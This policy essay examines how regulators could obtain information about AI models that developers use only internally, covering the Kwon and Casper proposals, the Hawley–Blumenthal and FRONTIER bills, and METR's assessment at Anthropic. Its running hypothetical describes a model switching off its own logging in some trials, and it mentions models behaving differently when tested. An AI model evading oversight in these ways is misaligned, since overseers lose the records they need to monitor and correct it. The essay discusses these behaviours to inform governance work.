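Suppose the developer whose model turned off its logging in four of 200 trials decides to keep that model for its own engineers. The FTC could order the company to describe the trials, though the commissioners might not know to ask. If the president issued a new order, Commerce could demand the results and the staff's memo under section 705, and it might also be able to inspect the laboratory, a power the EU lacks over model providers. Export law would give officials almost no basis to act if all the engineers were American and the weights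 stayed in California. Under the June framework, the company could choose not to contact the government.

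## Proposals to extend information powers to internal use

Most existing powers depend on a release, a public claim or a suspected breach, so they often do not cover a model that only the developer's own staff use. Reformers want to tie duties to something other than release, require developers to hand over full assessments rather than summaries, or let outsiders check for themselves.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, aims to start a discussion about governing internal use. It covers only highly advanced systems and explains how governments could in theory interpret some existing frameworks to cover them. It acknowledges that outsiders know little about how companies use AI internally, which makes rules hard to design.

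Kwon and Casper argue that internal use matters to the public even if every released model is safe, because companies use their internal models to build the next ones. They also think that if lawmakers consider a safety measure necessary for a model on sale, a developer should not be able to skip it by keeping a comparable model in-house.

### Triggers other than release

Kwon and Casper describe several possible triggers without recommending one. A law could apply based on how a model is used, including whether the company relies on its work, whether it can reach sensitive infrastructure, and whether it runs with fewer safeguards than a public version. A coding agent that wrote most of a company's software would then be covered even if the company called it an experiment. But regulators would have to rely on the company's own account of what the agent did.

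A numerical threshold would be easier to verify. Kwon and Casper suggest counting inference, the computing a model does when people use it. Suppose a law set the threshold at 10^24 operations. A model performs roughly two operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces, so a model with 500 billion active parameters would need about 10^12 operations per token. If staff generated a billion tokens a day, the model would take almost three years to reach the threshold. At 100 billion tokens a day, it would take ten days. The main weakness of this approach is that the count would be the same whether the model summarised meetings or designed its successor.

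Regulators could also require a new assessment when a model shows a particular ability or behaviour, such as sophisticated deception. In the earlier example, the model's switching off its activity records in four of 200 trials could trigger an immediate report. Under the state laws' quarterly schedule, officials might wait three months to hear of it. Kwon and Casper acknowledge the risk that companies would train their models to pass whatever test the law used.

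The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would apply to developers once they take steps to begin a training run. It covers anyone developing a system trained with more than 10^26 operations for use in interstate or foreign commerce. Developers would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and, on request, hand over code, training data, weights and detailed information about the system.

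The bill defines "deploy" as providing access to a system "outside the custody of the developer", so internal use is not deployment. However, the duty to hand over materials does not depend on deployment. Kwon and Casper's comparison of the laws lists the bill as having no enforcement mechanism for purely internal systems, but section 4(c) also fines developers that withhold materials at least $1 million a day.

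A developer could still argue that a model its staff use only for research is not "for use in" commerce. The department might reply that the research supports products the company sells across the country. Kwon and Casper also point out that the department can request materials only from companies it knows about, and the bill does not require developers to register.

The bill was still before the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

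### Regulating the company instead of the model

If duties apply to a whole company, regulators don't have to establish when each model moved from testing to use. Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (text dated 22 July 2026) takes this approach further than California or New York. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and base duties partly on how much a company earns and spends.

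| Developer | Financial test, over the previous 36 months | Main information duties for internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Register every year, publish a safety framework, file summaries of internal-use risks and hire an annual auditor |
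| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier to assess risks continuously |

Companies at each level also have the duties of the levels below. A company falls into a level only if it has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 operations, so the bill partly keeps the model-based test.

Spending is a sensible measure, since a company can spend billions on a model without selling it, but the bill also requires high revenue. A start-up that had spent $5 billion of investors' money and sold nothing would not count as large. Until it released something, it would only have to report critical safety incidents, even though this is the kind of company most likely to keep its best model internal. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has no revenue test and would cover such a start-up.

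The Under Secretary could raise the FRONTIER Act's thresholds but not lower them. If better algorithms let companies train dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to change the law. The bill had not become law by early December 2026.

### Full assessments instead of summaries

Kwon and Casper suggest adding the underlying test data and methods to California's confidential filings. They also suggest setting criteria for an adequate assessment and requiring further action when a company reports certain abilities or risks. In the example, California's OES would receive the records of all 200 trials rather than a sentence about four of them.

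The FRONTIER Act would only partly extend information powers to internal use. Large developers would still file summaries of internal-use risks, normally every three months. But a developer that redacted a published document would have to send the Under Secretary the full version without being asked, which neither California nor New York requires.

The bill is inconsistent about how much of the annual audit report officials would see. One clause gives them a redacted copy on request, but the general rule on redactions would give the Under Secretary the full text. Congress would need to resolve this, because the audit may contain much more detail than the company's own summary.

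The bill would also require reports of more incidents than the state laws do. Loss of control and unauthorised access to a model's weights would count even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI would therefore almost certainly have had to report the Hugging Face break-in, which OES decided was not reportable in California. The Under Secretary could make rules requiring more information in each report.

### Auditors, inspectors and direct access

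Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor would check whether a large developer followed its own safety framework. The developer would have to make available the records, staff and systems the auditor reasonably needed, but could require the auditor to read sensitive files on the developer's premises without taking notes.

A very large developer's verifier would also judge whether the framework was good enough, including for internal use. At least every six months, the verifier would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften the official version after seeing it.

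Officials could then ask for the unredacted report and its supporting materials. If the verifier had relied on the safety staff's memo about the four failed trials, they could obtain the memo without having known it existed. Under the EU's document power, officials have to think of asking for the memo.

If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could suspend the company's internal use of the model.

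The developer chooses its own verifier, so a lenient verifier might attract more business. The bill tries to prevent this by requiring verifiers to be independent of the AI industry and letting the government revoke the licence of any that overlook serious problems. However, it would also protect verifiers from most lawsuits, even after a catastrophe, unless someone could prove wilful misconduct.

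The Hawley–Blumenthal bill relies more on government testing. The Department of Energy would run classified tests, including simulated attacks by experts, and arrange independent evaluations where feasible. With the weights, the department's testers could examine a model that no customer had used. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

Apollo Research argued in May 2026 that evaluators need "white-box" access to study what happens inside a model, because a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

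Kwon and Casper describe another option for models that change constantly, in which companies would keep auditable records of modifications, tests and incidents, and regulators would visit periodically to inspect them. Monitoring software could run between visits. Periodic visits are less intrusive than stationing inspectors in the laboratory, as American nuclear regulators do at power plants, but inspectors would rely heavily on the records being complete.

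### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence of what inside access can reveal comes from a voluntary arrangement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about 15 interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

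*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the information it received: training metrics, computing power, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR also learned when models became available to most employees. A regulator could use these dates to find out how long a company had relied on a model before releasing it, or whether the company had released it at all. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models.

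Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain and would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. On Anthropic's version of a standard index of benchmark scores, progress was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

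METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the central estimate is right, six months of secret internal use now hides about as much progress as a year did before, so a reporting duty that starts at release is less useful than it was.

Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone could fit a single jump in ability followed by progress at the old rate, but that the unreleased internal models make this explanation untenable. An outside researcher who studied only released models could therefore have missed the acceleration.

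### What Anthropic withheld from the public

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR described each redaction that was important to its conclusions, though some were hard to describe clearly without revealing secrets. Brinsa quotes METR's warning that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

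METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version understated how much AI was accelerating research. It said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said it was "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

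The wording matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress, plausibly because of AI, at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing personally and had not seen the unredacted assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. A few days earlier, Anthropic had said in a securities filing only that it "may imminently meet" it.

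METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low. It disagreed about how close the company was to danger, finding it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Other voluntary reviews have had different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), completed in October, relied only on the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, but it made no redactions. For an earlier project, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' reasoning, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. Each company could approve which of its non-public evidence METR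 published.

METR learned far more than OES or New York's DFS can demand under their states' AI laws. But Anthropic could decline individual requests, and a company with something serious to hide could refuse the whole arrangement. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A congressional committee could do so without a new statute, and drafting a bill on internal use would give it an obvious legislative reason to ask for the unredacted assessment.

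### Leaked secrets and stolen weights

Every regulator or auditor who receives a copy of a company's secrets gives thieves another target. The danger is greatest for model weights, because anyone who steals them can run the model. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would let the Department of Energy demand weights but contains no rules on how the department must store them.

Kwon and Casper reply that regulators of banks, nuclear plants and medicines already handle confidential information. They also argue that competition pushes AI companies to move quickly and spend too little on security, so information is not necessarily safe just because it stays with the developer. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally leaked some of its own source code and blamed "human error" (Ball 2026, *Anthropic Code Crisis Creates Copyright Contradiction*). The code belonged to software that connects a model to an application,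 not to the model itself.

That leak shows that developers make mistakes, but not that the government would make fewer. A second copy adds risk even if both holders are careful. Letting officials test weights on the company's own computers would usually be better. The FRONTIER Act's option of reading documents on site offers similar protection for audits.

Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove information that could help other developers move faster. Brinsa reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but called the details commercially sensitive. Commercial sensitivity is a reasonable argument against publishing the evidence, but a much weaker one against showing it to a regulator, since Anthropic had already shown it to METR.

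### Cost and delay

METR's assessment took about 27 person-weeks. Repeating it twice a year at five companies would take about 275 person-weeks, or roughly six full-time staff. A government could afford that, and a company that spends $10 billion on AI development in three years certainly could. A full safety assessment would take more staff time, because METR examined only one question and did not test the models. The estimate also excludes the time Anthropic's staff spent answering questions and preparing data.

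The Hawley–Blumenthal bill sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day, which would have little effect on Google but could bankrupt a start-up within weeks. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that the bill provides no new funding, and argues that compulsory disclosure backed by such a penalty is already regulation in practice.

How much a proposal would delay a model's release depends on whether the company has to wait for permission. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would ban a company from releasing a model unless it was participating in the programme and had supplied the requested materials. The bill does not require the model to pass a test, but because it does not define participation, the department could argue that a company had to wait for testing to finish. With no extra money for testers, that wait might be long.

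Assessments that run alongside internal work, as METR's did, would usually let developers avoid delays. The FRONTIER Act's regular assessments would work this way, but a large developer would have to register before training or operating a frontier model. An emergency order could stop internal use, but only after the Secretary made at least a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk.

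### Whether regulators could interpret the evidence

Officials may receive thousands of pages and still not know what they mean. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain. A general consumer protection office would have more difficulty interpreting such evidence.

Brinsa gives an example of how raw information could mislead an official. In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated on average that their best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence and estimated that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. The two estimates can differ because writing code faster does not shorten a training run, and many quick experiments lead nowhere. An official who had the polls but could not question the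 researchers might conclude that progress was six times as fast as METR estimated.

This is a good reason for regulators to combine documents with interviews and outside expertise. METR, for example, provides technical assistance to the AI Office, whose own staff is small. But only a few organisations have this kind of experience, and those that also work with developers need to stay independent enough to contradict them.

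Giving officials only a summary would reduce their reading but would not solve the problem, because the company would have made the difficult judgments for them. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised a staff survey for faults including its small sample and imprecise questions. METR also noted that the report relied substantially on internal evidence presented only in summary. An ordinary reader therefore could not have checked that evidence.

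### Less candid assessments

A company might stop writing frank assessments if regulators could demand them. Its lawyers could tell staff to describe the four failed trials as "unexpected logging behaviour", discuss the details by phone, or not run the trials at all. Anthropic expressed more doubt in the private version of its August report than in the public one, which suggests that this concern is realistic.

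The comparison also suggests that confidentiality helps developers to be candid. Anthropic let METR read the more candid version, so a developer can be open with an outside reviewer, at least one that cannot fine it. No one has measured whether developers would be as candid with a regulator. California's lawsuit, which cites OpenAI's own disclosures, can only make them more cautious.

Lawmakers could require certain tests and set standards for how companies record them, as Kwon and Casper suggest, so that developers can't avoid bad results by declining to look for them. As another safeguard, the FRONTIER Act has the verifier write its own report and lets it question staff as well as read their memos.

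A broader power would also need penalties that leave a company worse off for hiding a failure than for admitting it. Kwon and Casper suggest making executives personally liable if they knowingly misrepresent internal systems. Lawmakers could pair that with leniency for companies that promptly report and fix a problem.
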